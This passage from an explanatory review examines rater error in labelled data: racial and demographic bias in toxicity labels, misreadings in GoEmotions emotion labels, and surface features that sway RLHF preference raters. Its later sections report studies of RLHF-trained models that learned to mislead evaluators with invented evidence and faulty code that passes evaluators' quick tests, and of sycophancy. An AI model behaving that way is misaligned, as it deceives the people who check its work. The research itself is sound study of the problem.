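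### Telling raters who is speaking

Sap and colleagues ran an experiment on Mechanical Turk to find out whether raters' assumptions about a tweet's author affect their labels. They used 1,351 tweets from the two collections. One group of workers saw only the tweet, another also saw its likely dialect, and a third saw the tweet and its author's likely race. Five workers in each group judged each tweet, answering "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether it was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone. The table shows the share of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English.

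| Information shown with the tweet | Offensive to anyone | Offensive to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Likely race of the author | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information significantly reduced ratings of offensiveness to anyone. For the raters' own offence, only the effect of race was significant.

This is stronger evidence than the correlation because all three groups judged the same tweets. The result doesn't depend on whether tweets in the dialect are as offensive on average as other tweets, or on how the tweets were collected. The difference between the groups must come from the information they received or from the people in them. The groups contained different workers (110, 143 and 81), but each group was between 72% and 77% white.

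However, besides identifying the dialect or the author, the instructions told workers that certain words "are considered harmless" in African American English or when Black people use them. Some workers may have understood the tweets better as a result, while others may have just followed the hint. Sap and colleagues add that some may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. Also, the figures are shares of individual answers, so they don't show how many majority labels would have changed.

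### The same pattern in five datasets

In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained a simple word-based model on each of five collections of labelled tweets, including the two that Sap and colleagues had used. They then ran the models on new tweets by people whose vocabulary was typical of either Black or white Americans. The table shows how often each model applied the main negative label.

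| Who labelled the training tweets | Label | Black-aligned tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers (2016) | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| Feminist and anti-racism activists (2016) | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| Crowd workers (2017) | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| Researchers (2017) | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| Crowd workers (2018) | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |

The gap between Black-aligned and white-aligned tweets appears even in the model trained on activists' labels, so hiring raters who care about discrimination may not be enough to remove it. Some of the gap comes from differences in vocabulary. When Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets that contained the same reclaimed slur, most gaps shrank and some reversed. Among these tweets, the model trained on the 2017 crowd labels classified 57.8% of Black-aligned tweets as hate speech, compared with 64.5% of white-aligned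 ones. But among tweets containing a common sexist insult, the model trained on the 2018 crowd labels classified 7.4% of Black-aligned tweets as hateful, compared with 2.7% of white-aligned ones.

Davidson and colleagues can't rule out that the two sets of tweets contain different amounts of real abuse. A model's errors also don't always match those of its raters. The 2018 model labeled 2.8% of Black-aligned tweets as spam, compared with 1.5% of white-aligned ones, but Sap and colleagues had found that raters of the same collection were slightly less likely to use the spam label for tweets in African American English.

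Similar gaps appear in software still in use. *How AI Fails* (2025) reports that an open toxicity model gave African American English an average toxicity score of 0.28, compared with 0.15 for standard American English. This comparison also depends on the assumption that the two samples are equally toxic.

### Raters' beliefs

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) measured what raters believed, which none of the comparisons above did. In the study, 641 people in the United States rated the same 15 posts. Five posts expressed anti-Black views, five were in African American English, and five contained swearwords that didn't refer to any group. The raters also answered questions about their politics and their views on race, free speech, tradition and the harm of hate speech.

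Raters' beliefs correlated strongly with their ratings of the anti-Black posts. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated these posts as less offensive (−0.51) and less racist (−0.57). People who thought that hate speech harms its targets rated them as more offensive (0.45) and more racist (0.53).

For the dialect posts, the connections were weak or absent. Racist beliefs correlated at 0.09 with ratings of how racist the posts were, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation. None of the measured beliefs was significantly linked to ratings of offensiveness. Black and white raters didn't differ significantly either, although Sap and colleagues had expected white raters to find the posts more offensive. The study included only about 80 Black raters, so it could have missed a small difference. It also left swearwords out of the dialect posts, which outsiders may misread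 most. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that raters of the author's race will read a dialect differently from other raters.

In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black people rated each post. Conservatives rated the dialect posts as more offensive and more racist than liberals did, and the difference in racism ratings was larger for posts with the reclaimed slur. But many of the dialect posts contained swearing, and conservatives in the first study had also rated swearing unrelated to the dialect as more offensive. They may therefore have been reacting partly to the profanity.

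### Differences between groups of raters

*Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Thekinen et al., 2022) compared how demographic groups labelled English Wikipedia comments, each of which had about ten raters. Native speakers of English labelled 16.9% of comments toxic, and non-native speakers 11.8%. Women used the label more often than men (16.4% and 12.1%), and people over 30 more often than younger people (15.1% and 12.5%). The same groups also more often labelled comments as personal attacks and as aggressive, though those two sets of labels came from the same people rating the same comments.

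Non-native speakers report less offence than native speakers, whereas unfamiliarity with African American English seems to make raters report too much. Non-native speakers may miss insults that native speakers recognise, which would be an error, or they may understand the insults and mind them less. The rates alone can't distinguish these explanations.

Liu and colleagues then modelled each rater's accuracy as the sum of an overall average, an effect for each demographic category and the rater's individual deviation. They did this separately for toxic and non-toxic comments. Age and language had significant effects in most of their tests, gender in some and education in none. But they had no answer key, so they treated the majority label as the truth. If only a minority of raters recognised a coded insult, they would look inaccurate by this measure, and filtering them out would reinforce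 the majority's mistake.

*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) compared toxicity labels from members of the group a post mentions with labels from outsiders. The study recruited 828 raters in the United States to label 6,822 posts about eight groups, including Muslims, women and Asian people. Three group members and three outsiders rated each post. Group members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts, and outsiders called posts toxic more often overall. Outsiders gave higher toxicity ratings than group members to posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, but lower ratings to posts about Asian people.

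Chance could account for much of the 27.5%. If 70% of people in both groups considered a post toxic, the majority of three group members and the majority of three outsiders would still disagree 34% of the time. But chance doesn't explain why outsiders erred more often towards "toxic" for some groups and towards "not toxic" for others.

Outsiders' labels can be wrong here because Suvarna and colleagues asked whether a post would be toxic to the group it targeted. As in Amin and colleagues' experiment, outsiders had to estimate other people's reactions. Suvarna and colleagues use the group members' labels as the gold standard, but three people are a small sample of any group.

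Labels can differ greatly by raters' race even when most of the variation comes from the texts. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) attributes 92% of the variation in sexism labels to differences between tweets, and found no significant effect of age or gender. But Black raters' odds of labeling a tweet sexist were 5.5 times those of white raters, and Latino raters' odds were about half those of white raters. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) found that Black raters' judgments about bias in AI-generated images were closer than other groups' to the judgments of raters who applied a safety policy, so the other groups made more mistakes if the policy is the standard.

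### Why small effects can still matter

Large datasets with detailed rater information suggest that any one demographic characteristic explains little of the variation in labels. *D3CODE* (2024) collected judgments of offensiveness from 4,309 people in 21 countries. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed this dataset and two others. No single characteristic explained more than 6.2% of the variation among labels for the same text. Two raters from the same demographic group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups, while overall agreement ranged from 63% to 71%.

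Effects of this size are easy to overlook between individuals but can still change a crowd's answer. Suppose that 55% of one group and 45% of another consider a post offensive. Two people from the same group will agree 50.5% of the time, and two from different groups 49.5% of the time. If the groups are equally large, group membership explains only 1% of the variation in labels. But the majority of 101 independent raters from the first group will call the post offensive about 84% of the time, while the majority of 101 from the second group will call it inoffensive just as often.

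Wang and colleagues make the same point about averages. Averaging does not remove a shift common to the raters' group, just as it does not remove the shared offset b. But a ten-point shift can change a majority vote only when opinion is fairly evenly divided, so most posts that nearly everyone finds harmless will keep the same label.

Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, looked for such reversals between countries. They searched over a thousand records and found only eight safety datasets that reported both their raters' demographics and geographic background. They grouped countries into cultural zones using a worldwide survey of values. Cultural zones and demographics such as age, gender and ethnicity each reduced the unexplained variation between raters by about 5% on average. After accounting for demographics,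 cultural zone improved predictions in six of the eight datasets and made no significant difference in the other two.

To estimate how often culture could change a label, Saakyan and colleagues divided countries into four broad groups by their values. They then counted the items that raters from exactly one of these groups would probably judge unsafe. These made up about 10% of items in most of the datasets they could test. For instance, all five raters from one group judged a comment criticising the Catholic Church harmful, while none of the eight raters from another group did.

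The 10% figure depends on a lenient rule that counted an item if two of three raters from one group voted "unsafe" and the other groups clearly judged it safe, so a single rater could decide the outcome. With a stricter threshold, the figure fell to about 3%. For these items, a crowd from one part of the world would probably miss an objection common in another, but the method doesn't show that either side misunderstood the text.

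Other analyses find no overall demographic effect. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) examined four datasets with models that accounted for each rater's habits. In the two datasets analysed in full, no demographic characteristic or attitude had a clear effect by itself. Some effects appeared only in combination. In one dataset, for example, hateful words raised older people's offensiveness ratings more than younger people's. The method deliberately shrinks small and uncertain effects towards zero, so it can't rule them out.

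A group can also rate some comments higher and others lower without changing its average. In *Are we chasing ghosts?*, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026) therefore measured whether opinions on a comment form separate clusters and whether those clusters match groups of raters. Gender and race consistently explained some of this division in four datasets. But in two datasets with about five raters per comment, some comments stayed divided however the researchers grouped the raters. Much disagreement about toxicity may therefore have little to do with demographic background, or involve groups with too few raters to detect.

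### Can sincere offence be an error?

One position is that each text has a correct label, which careful people can find by applying a definition. *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025) takes this position, and had three people relabel a hate speech dataset to correct its errors, using the United Nations' definition. A single label is useful to a platform, which has to either remove a post or leave it up, and a published definition gives users something to appeal to. But someone has to choose the definition, and it may not settle every case. The three people's agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was only 0.52 for hate speech, compared with 0.71 for sentiment.

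The opposing position, often called perspectivism, is that labels record points of view. *Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (2026) treats every hate speech label as "a valid expression of an individual's perspective". *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) describes research that treats disagreement between social groups as a real difference in evaluation rather than error. Perspectivism preserves objections that a majority vote would erase. Taken literally, however, it leaves no way to say that a rater misread a sentence, and it gives equal standing to people who see nothing wrong with anti-Black posts because they hold racist beliefs.

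Even an honest answer to "Is this offensive to you?" can rest on a misunderstanding, just as raters can misjudge other people's reactions or misapply a written definition. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) discuss pairs of test sentences that use the same word differently. "That's only natural for a queer like you" is an attack, while "We fought hard for queer rights" expresses solidarity. A rater who takes the second sentence as an attack on gay people may be sincerely offended but has misunderstood it.

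In the experiment that told raters about dialect and race, raters who knew the likely race of a tweet's author were 12 percentage points less likely than uninformed raters to say that a dialect tweet could offend someone. If every tweet has one correct label, this difference means that at least one group made shared errors. If the correct label depends on what the author meant, the uninformed raters probably made most of the errors. But the instructions may also have made the informed raters too lenient, and there was no answer key to check either group against.

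If labels express raters' perspectives, all the groups may have answered correctly, because some were judging a tweet by a stranger and others a tweet by someone who was probably Black. The error then lies in how people use the labels. A platform that relies on the uninformed raters will remove tweets that seem toxic to readers who don't know the speaker, even if the tweets' usual audience would see nothing wrong with them.

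A reasonable compromise is to call a label an error if the rater would withdraw it once they understood what the words mean and who is speaking. Raters' own offence fell from 26.9% to 18.0%, which suggests that some had misread the tweets. To test this properly, researchers could translate the dialect into standard English without telling raters whether the original words were harmless. Raters who withdrew their objection would have misunderstood the tweet, while the rest would be applying their own standard.

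## Shared misreadings in sentiment and emotion labels

People can understand a post and still disagree about whether it is offensive. Labels for sentiment (positive, negative or neutral) and emotion often leave less room for personal standards, because raters are asked what the writer expressed. A rater who takes a sarcastic complaint for praise has made a mistake. *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis* (2021) holds that emotion labelling mostly lacks clear right and wrong answers. That is reasonable for a choice between joy and excitement, but not for a choice between praise and complaint. Such mistakes are hard to confirm, however, because few datasets include the writer's own label.

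### How GoEmotions got its labels

For *GoEmotions* (2020), Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues had 82 people label 58,009 English Reddit comments. The raters chose from 27 emotions and "neutral", and could choose more than one. They were all native English speakers from India, and saw each comment without its author or subreddit (the forum where it was posted).

Three raters labelled each comment, and two more joined if no two of them agreed on any label. Before training a model, Demszky and colleagues dropped every label that only one rater had chosen. Two votes were therefore enough to keep a label, even when five raters had labelled the comment. On 63% of comments, the most popular label had exactly two votes.

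Suppose 30% of raters would misread a certain slang phrase as anger. At least two of the first three raters would make this mistake 22% of the time, and the wrong label would stay. A larger crowd would usually outvote it. So a wrong label in GoEmotions may come from a misreading that most raters shared, or from too few votes.

The instructions also told raters to choose "neutral" if they weren't certain that a comment expressed emotion. The label, which makes up 26% of all labels, therefore covers both comments without emotion and comments that raters couldn't interpret. A rater who didn't get a joke and chose "neutral" was following the instructions, but a model trained on that label learns to classify the joke as unemotional. Raters could instead tick a box for especially difficult comments, but they did so for only 1.6% of comments.

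To demonstrate the quality of the labels, Demszky and colleagues compared each rater's judgments with the other raters'. They found significant agreement on 27 dimensions of emotion, the same as the number of emotions on the list. Like any measure of agreement, this shows that the raters' labels were consistent, not that they were correct.

They also found that raters agreed most on emotions with distinctive words, such as "thanks" for gratitude and "lol" for amusement. Swearing was associated with anger and annoyance. Much of this reflects how people write, since angry people often swear. But raters who rely on such words will also agree on the wrong label when a writer swears in delight or says "thanks" sarcastically.

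### A data vendor's audit

Surge AI, a company that sells data labelling, drew 1,000 random comments from GoEmotions and asked its own workers whether the original emotion labels were reasonably accurate. The workers found strong errors in 308 of the labels (The Next Web, 2022). Allowing only for sampling error, the rate for the whole dataset is between about 28% and 34%.

Other uncertainties are larger. Surge AI had a commercial interest in finding errors, and it doesn't report how many workers checked each comment or how often they agreed. But the workers were judging a label they had already been shown, and ImageNet's raters tended to accept labels presented this way. If Surge AI's workers did the same, 31% would be too low. The blog post *Annotation Datasets* (2022) gives some independent support for the general complaint, though not for the figure. It mentions so many inconsistencies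 in GoEmotions that its author wrote a software package to deal with them.

Surge AI published 25 of the comments, with guesses about what had gone wrong:

- "hell yeah my brother" has the label "annoyance". The raters probably took a mild swearword as a sign of irritation, when the whole phrase is friendly and enthusiastic.
- "Yay, cold McDonald's. My favorite." has the label "love". The individual words are positive, but few people are delighted by a cold burger.
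- "Hi dying, I'm dad!" has the label "neutral". It's a stock joke in which a father pretends that "I'm dying" is an introduction. Raters who didn't know the joke had little reason to choose "amusement".

These labels are errors if they are meant to record what the writer expressed, and each has a plausible cause that would affect many raters. If Surge AI used the filtered labels, at least two raters chose each of them. But some of the published mistakes don't fit any such explanation. For example, one comment that calls two children repulsive is labeled "approval", and Surge AI can't explain why.

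Surge AI attributes the misreadings to the missing context and the raters' unfamiliarity with American culture. Context clearly matters for some comments, such as "his traps hide the fucking sun", which Surge AI traced to a bodybuilding forum, where "traps" are upper-back muscles. According to *Emo Pillars* (2025), a 2023 analysis of GoEmotions found that more labels fit a comment when its context is missing. A label can therefore be a sensible reading of the comment alone and still be wrong about what the writer meant.

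The cultural explanation is plausible but untested. Demszky and colleagues defended their choice of raters by citing a study in which Indian and American English speakers judged emotions along largely the same dimensions. But that study was about tone of voice, so it is weak evidence about how raters interpret slang and memes. A proper test would give the same comments to Indian and American raters, with and without showing them the subreddit. Neither Surge AI nor Demszky and colleagues did this.

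### Checks by researchers

*On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) reports that 27 of the 82 GoEmotions raters had very low agreement with the majority on the disgust label (a kappa below 0.3). This shows that raters applied the label differently, but not that the 27 were wrong. Their habits could still affect many comments, because each rater labelled about 2,371 on average, according to *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021).

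*Fear Is Not Always Fear* (2026) used a language model to review comments that earlier checks had marked as suspicious, and changed the labels of 31 GoEmotions training comments as a result. This re-annotation is too small to give an error rate. Results improved slightly on all three performance measures, but the same procedure made results worse on a second emotion dataset and had mixed effects on a third. The language model was shown the existing labels, which may have influenced its answers.

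In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared labels with a better standard, the writers' own reports of their emotions, though for new posts and not for GoEmotions itself. They asked 123 US social media users to submit their own recent posts and mark the emotions they had expressed, using the GoEmotions categories. This produced 729 posts, many with images. Six other people then labelled each post. Three shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and three differed on at least two of these. Five language models from 2023 and 2024 also labelled the posts.

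In the table, precision is the share of the majority's chosen emotions that the author had also chosen. Recall is the share of the author's chosen emotions that the majority also chose. The last column groups the 28 categories into seven broad ones.

| Majority vote of | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 with broad categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters similar to the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
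| Raters different from the author | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.54 |

Scores stayed low even with broad categories, so the raters weren't just confusing neighbouring emotions such as joy and excitement. Voting probably increased the misses. Individual raters found 39% of the author's emotions if they were similar to the author and 35% if they weren't, but majority votes among three raters captured only 29% and 24%. The two sets of figures are averaged differently, but Condorcet's theorem does predict a drop when most raters miss something.

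Some of these emotions weren't visible in the post. One poster introduced a pet dove called Toki and marked love, excitement and optimism, but a stranger could hardly have inferred all three. Posts from Reddit discussions often lacked the surrounding conversation. Such missing information affects every rater alike, but it can't explain all the misses, since the language models were given the same screenshots and found more of the emotions without losing precision.

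The labels that writers gave their own posts are also imperfect. Li and colleagues judged that 9.2% of them had no reasonable basis in the post, and some writers chose "neutral" for posts that seemed emotional. Some may have labeled what they felt rather than what they wrote. Still, this study gives stronger evidence of rater error than Surge AI's audit because its reference labels come from the people whose emotions the raters were trying to identify.

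### Age, gender and culture

Li and colleagues' raters did only slightly better when they were similar to the text's author. Larger studies of sentiment also find small differences between groups of raters, but they can't show which group is right.

Ding, You and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Annotator Demographics on Sentiment Dataset Labeling*, recruited 1,034 people in the United States and kept the ratings of 886. Raters scored the speaker's attitude from −3 to +3 in 500 short video clips of people giving opinions. They were given either the full clip or only its text, sound or picture, and each version received about 15 ratings.

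Ratings rose by 0.0045 points per year of the rater's age, so a 40-year difference would shift a rating by about 0.18 points. The gender difference was 0.066 points and barely significant. Ethnicity had no significant effect by itself, but it interacted with gender. By comparison, in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023), people aged 60 to 64 gave offensiveness ratings 0.31 points higher than those aged 18 to 25.

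Ding and colleagues then tested how much the mix of raters could change a model's measured accuracy. They weighted 16 age and gender groups to make the new labels as similar as possible to the dataset's original ones, and then as different as possible. One model's accuracy at classifying clips as positive or negative was 77.8% with the first weighting and 72.9% with the second.

This 4.9-point gap is an extreme case. With weights that matched the US population, the model scored 77.0%, less than a point below the best result. The gap may also partly reflect noise. Each clip had about 15 raters across 16 groups, or roughly one per group on average, so a weighting that favours small groups relies on very few people. That would lower accuracy even if the groups didn't differ systematically.

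The raters had to judge the speaker's attitude, not give their own opinion, so one age group may well be more accurate than another. But nobody asked the speakers what they meant. Older people may also understand the clips equally well but use the scale differently. The study therefore shows that the age groups rated differently, but it doesn't establish that any group made an error.

In *Addressing Age-Related Bias in Sentiment Analysis*, Díaz, Johnson and colleagues (2018) studied age in the text, not the age of raters. They replaced "old" with "young" in 121 sentences from a community of older bloggers and ran both versions through 15 sentiment programs. The programs were 66% more likely to rate the "young" versions as positive relative to neutral.

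The published regression gives little support for blaming the crowds whose labels trained the programs. The 66% difference appears to describe programs based on word lists. For programs trained on labelled text, the regression multiplies the ratio of 1.66 by 0.59, which gives 0.98, or almost no difference.

Díaz and colleagues also collected sentiment labels for about 14,000 texts from more than 1,400 people. *Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender Across NLP Tasks*, by Biester, Sharma and colleagues, compared men's and women's labels in this dataset and three others. In the sentiment data, men more often chose "somewhat positive" or "somewhat negative", while women more often chose "neutral" or the extremes. This was the only significant difference in the four datasets, and it may just reflect how people use a scale. Men and women agreed equally well with the combined label.

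In another dataset, three men and three women rated the emotions in 1,000 headlines. The men seemed to give more ratings near zero, but the difference wasn't significant, and one or two unusual raters could have produced it. Biester and colleagues suggest that gender may matter more for hate speech, which often targets people because of their identity.

The evidence that background causes shared misreadings is weaker for sentiment and emotion labels than for toxicity labels. Sap and colleagues showed that giving raters information about a speaker's dialect or race changed their labels for the same tweets, whereas the sentiment studies compare existing groups. All the raters in Ding and colleagues' study lived in one country, and the claim about Indian raters and American slang rests mainly on a vendor's examples.

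### When every rater has the same bias

If raters have different biases, a model can estimate and correct them without an answer key. Hagerer, Szabo and colleagues, in *End-to-End Annotator Bias Approximation on Crowdsourced Single-Label Sentiment Analysis*, do this for datasets in which each text has only one label. A neural network reads the text and estimates its true sentiment. A confusion matrix for each rater, or group of raters, then converts this estimate into a prediction of the label that the rater will give:

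P(rater c chooses j) = Σᵢ P(truth is i, given the text) × T_c(i, j),

where T_c is the rater's matrix. The training procedure adjusts the network and the matrices until they predict the observed labels well. Hagerer and colleagues changed the usual training objective so that each matrix would match the rater's actual rate of departure from the network's estimates.

The researchers tested the method on hotel reviews that men and women had written and scored themselves. The two groups' matrices were nearly identical, and both matched the network's estimate about 90% of the time. When they replaced 80% of the men's labels with random ones, the men's matrix changed accordingly. On a set of sentences about organic food, split among ten raters, modelling each rater separately raised accuracy from 45.8% to 50.5%.

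The method cannot detect a bias that all the raters share. Let q be the true probabilities of positive and negative for a text, B a matrix for the misreading they share, and R_c a matrix for rater c's individual errors. Rater c's labels then follow the distribution qBR_c. The model can fit these labels perfectly by treating qB as the truth and R_c as the rater's whole bias.

For example, suppose that a fifth of negative comments are sarcastic and that every rater reads them as praise. Rater A chooses the label that fits their reading 95% of the time, and rater B does so 90% of the time. The network can learn from these labels that the sarcastic comments are positive, and the matrices will then show accuracies of 95% and 90%. The raters' real accuracy on negative comments is 77% and 74%. Testing on more labels from the same crowd would make the mistake look correct, but asking the writers,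 as Li and colleagues did, could reveal it.

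## Surface features that raters reward together in preference labels

An emotion label can be checked by asking the writer of the post which emotion they meant to express, but a preference label has no comparable reference. A rater reads a request and two or more AI responses, then picks the best one. Raters can legitimately prefer a brisk tone or a tidy layout, but they make an error when such a feature leads them to accept a false statement or choose a response they would have rejected after checking it.

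### From one choice to a trained chatbot

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these choices to train chatbots. Developers first train a reward model, a program that scores responses, to predict which response raters will choose. Most use the Bradley-Terry formula,

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where r is a response's score and σ turns the difference into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Developers then adjust the chatbot so that its responses score higher. The formula has no place for the reason behind a choice, so if raters choose some responses because they are right and others because they sound sure of themselves, both qualities raise the score.

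Raters can see at a glance whether a response is long, neatly laid out or confident, but checking its facts takes time. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested which faults affect raters' overall scores. Crowd workers checked 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides for ten kinds of error, while other workers scored the same texts from 1 to 5. Refusing to answer lowered the score most. Factual errors and misrepresenting information from the request lowered it much less. Workers also agreed less about factual errors (0.64 on a chance-corrected scale) than about refusals (0.94).

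Some of the texts were decoys that the same AI model had written for a different request. Their statements were irrelevant to the request but no more likely to be false, and workers were told to judge facts regardless of the request. They still marked more factual errors in the decoys. A bad overall impression seems to have influenced their answers to a specific factual question.

### Confident wording and factual errors

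In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied the tone of the responses by instructing five AI models to answer, for example, in a cautious and uncertain way or in an authoritative and persuasive way. Workers saw the 1,500 responses but not the instructions. Because the instructions might also change how many errors the responses contained, the researchers checked the facts in 300 of the responses. The table shows the share of responses marked as containing a factual error, excluding refusals.

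| Hidden instruction | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be confident | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowd workers reported the fewest errors in confident responses, although the researchers found the most errors there. The workers reported errors at a little over half the researchers' rate for cautious responses, and at less than a tenth of the researchers' rate for confident ones.

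The researchers' rates rest on about 60 responses each, so the rise from 12.5% to 24.6% could be chance. The cautious responses were also shorter, with fewer claims to get wrong. But chance can't plausibly explain the gap between 2.2% and 24.6%. Hosking and colleagues admit that their own labels aren't strictly unbiased, since they knew what they were testing. Still, this is good evidence of a shared error of fact rather than a difference in taste. The workers were told to look facts up, but most apparently either didn't or still missed the errors.

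Confident responses also tended to get higher overall scores (a correlation of 0.68), though this may be partly because better responses sound more confident. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose responses received similar scores. The models differed in many other ways, so Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness.

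### Wrong answers that survive a quick check

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested more directly what happens when developers train a model to win raters' approval. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, they compared people's judgments of two small language models before and after RLHF, on tasks with known answers.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The researchers ran this task with two reward models. One was trained on people's judgments of such arguments, made without a time limit, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare chatbots' responses.

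| Measure | Reward model | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' error rate | Untimed judgments | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Evaluators' error rate | Chatbot Arena | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted | Untimed judgments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted | Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% |

The model's accuracy barely changed, but it had learned to defend wrong answers with invented or selective evidence and with consistent but untrue arguments. The last two rows cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the rise. An error rate of 58.5% is worse than the 50% expected from guessing between two answers.

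The programming task shows how a shared shortcut can make raters agree. Ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. In a pilot, Wen and colleagues noticed that students typically ran two or three simple tests, so they trained the model to pass the two simplest tests for each problem. The students' verdicts correlated at 0.63 with one another and 0.59 with the results of those two tests, but only 0.49 with whether the program worked. Much of their agreement may therefore have come from checking the same easy cases. After training, the model more often wrote faulty programs that passed the students' tests, and the students' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%.

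The time limits were tight for passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and more time would probably have reduced the errors. Both models were also small, even for 2024, so the figures are weak evidence of how often today's chatbots mislead people.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether raters encourage it by analysing 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which crowd workers had picked the more helpful response. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, and a statistical model estimated how each feature affected the workers' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors. But no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by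 more than about six percentage points, and workers also favoured truthful responses.

Sharma and colleagues then wrote requests in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions. Five crowd workers compared a response that agreed with the user with one that corrected the user and explained why. The workers couldn't look anything up, and the agreeing response was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts, so it was unusually persuasive. The workers generally preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise.

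The study's most striking results come from a reward model for the chatbot Claude 2 rather than from human raters. The model scored the agreeing response above a bare correction for 95% of misconceptions, and above a correction with an explanation for 45% of the hardest ones. The 95% figure partly reflects a preference for detail, since the bare corrections included no explanation. The crowd workers didn't hold the misconceptions, so their wrong choices show that false arguments persuaded them, not that they enjoyed being agreed with.

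Agreement is often the right response, because users are often right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, accounted for this in a larger audit of HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, whose raters were in five countries. A language model labeled whether each user's claim was valid and rated how far each response agreed with it. On 299 test items, the model's labels for whether agreement was inappropriate matched the majority of three researchers 92% of the time. The last column of the table is calculated from the others.

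| Dataset | Chosen response agreed more | Agreed equally | Agreed less | More agreeable response won, when they differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Raters have a weak overall preference for agreeable responses, and some of it is justified. When users made valid factual claims, raters chose the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one, by 14 to 15 percentage points in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, where agreement is usually a mistake, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF. In Community Alignment, raters favoured the less agreeable response to such claims by 2.3 points.

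Chatbot Arena's voters judge responses to their own requests, so they may enjoy having their views confirmed, whereas HH-RLHF's workers only imagined that they had written the request. This could explain the difference on moral claims, but the datasets also differ in topics and responses. Agreeable responses may also be warmer or more detailed, and the audit doesn't control for those qualities. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple claim that raters generally reward flattery. They also cite a 2026 analysis of four datasets that found more sycophancy in preferred responses, though again the differences were small.

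### What people choose when the content stays the same

A longer response often contains more information, and a list can be easier to follow than a paragraph. Raters who choose longer or list-formatted responses may simply be recognising better answers. Hosking and colleagues found that scores rose with length until repetition became a problem, which fits both a bias towards length and a sensible preference for fuller answers.

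Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, separated the two by changing one feature at a time. To study length, they had GPT-4o answer a question, make the answer longer without changing anything else, and then shorten the long version again. They compared the long version with this shortened one instead of with the original, because any side effects of rewriting should then appear in both. They used the same procedure to add and remove list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness.

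For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. They could declare a tie, and the majority decided the result. Participants came from the United States and the United Kingdom, had passed a test for AI-related work, and had to justify each choice. Three of the researchers judged the vagueness pairs because these concerned research on language technology. Four reward models then scored the same pairs.

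| Exaggerated feature | How often people chose it | How often reward models scored it higher |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| List formatting | About as often as the reward models | 89.5% |
| Agreement with the user | About 50% | Slightly less often than people |
| Vagueness | Much less often than the reward models | About 61% |

People disliked padding and the reward models preferred it, a gap of 26 points, so the models' preference wasn't copied from people like these. The gap for jargon was about as large, but there people disliked it and the reward models were nearly neutral. People strongly preferred lists, and the reward models' preference was no stronger. Neither people nor reward models favoured agreement overall, but general-purpose language models used as judges chose the more agreeable response roughly 75% to 85% of the time.

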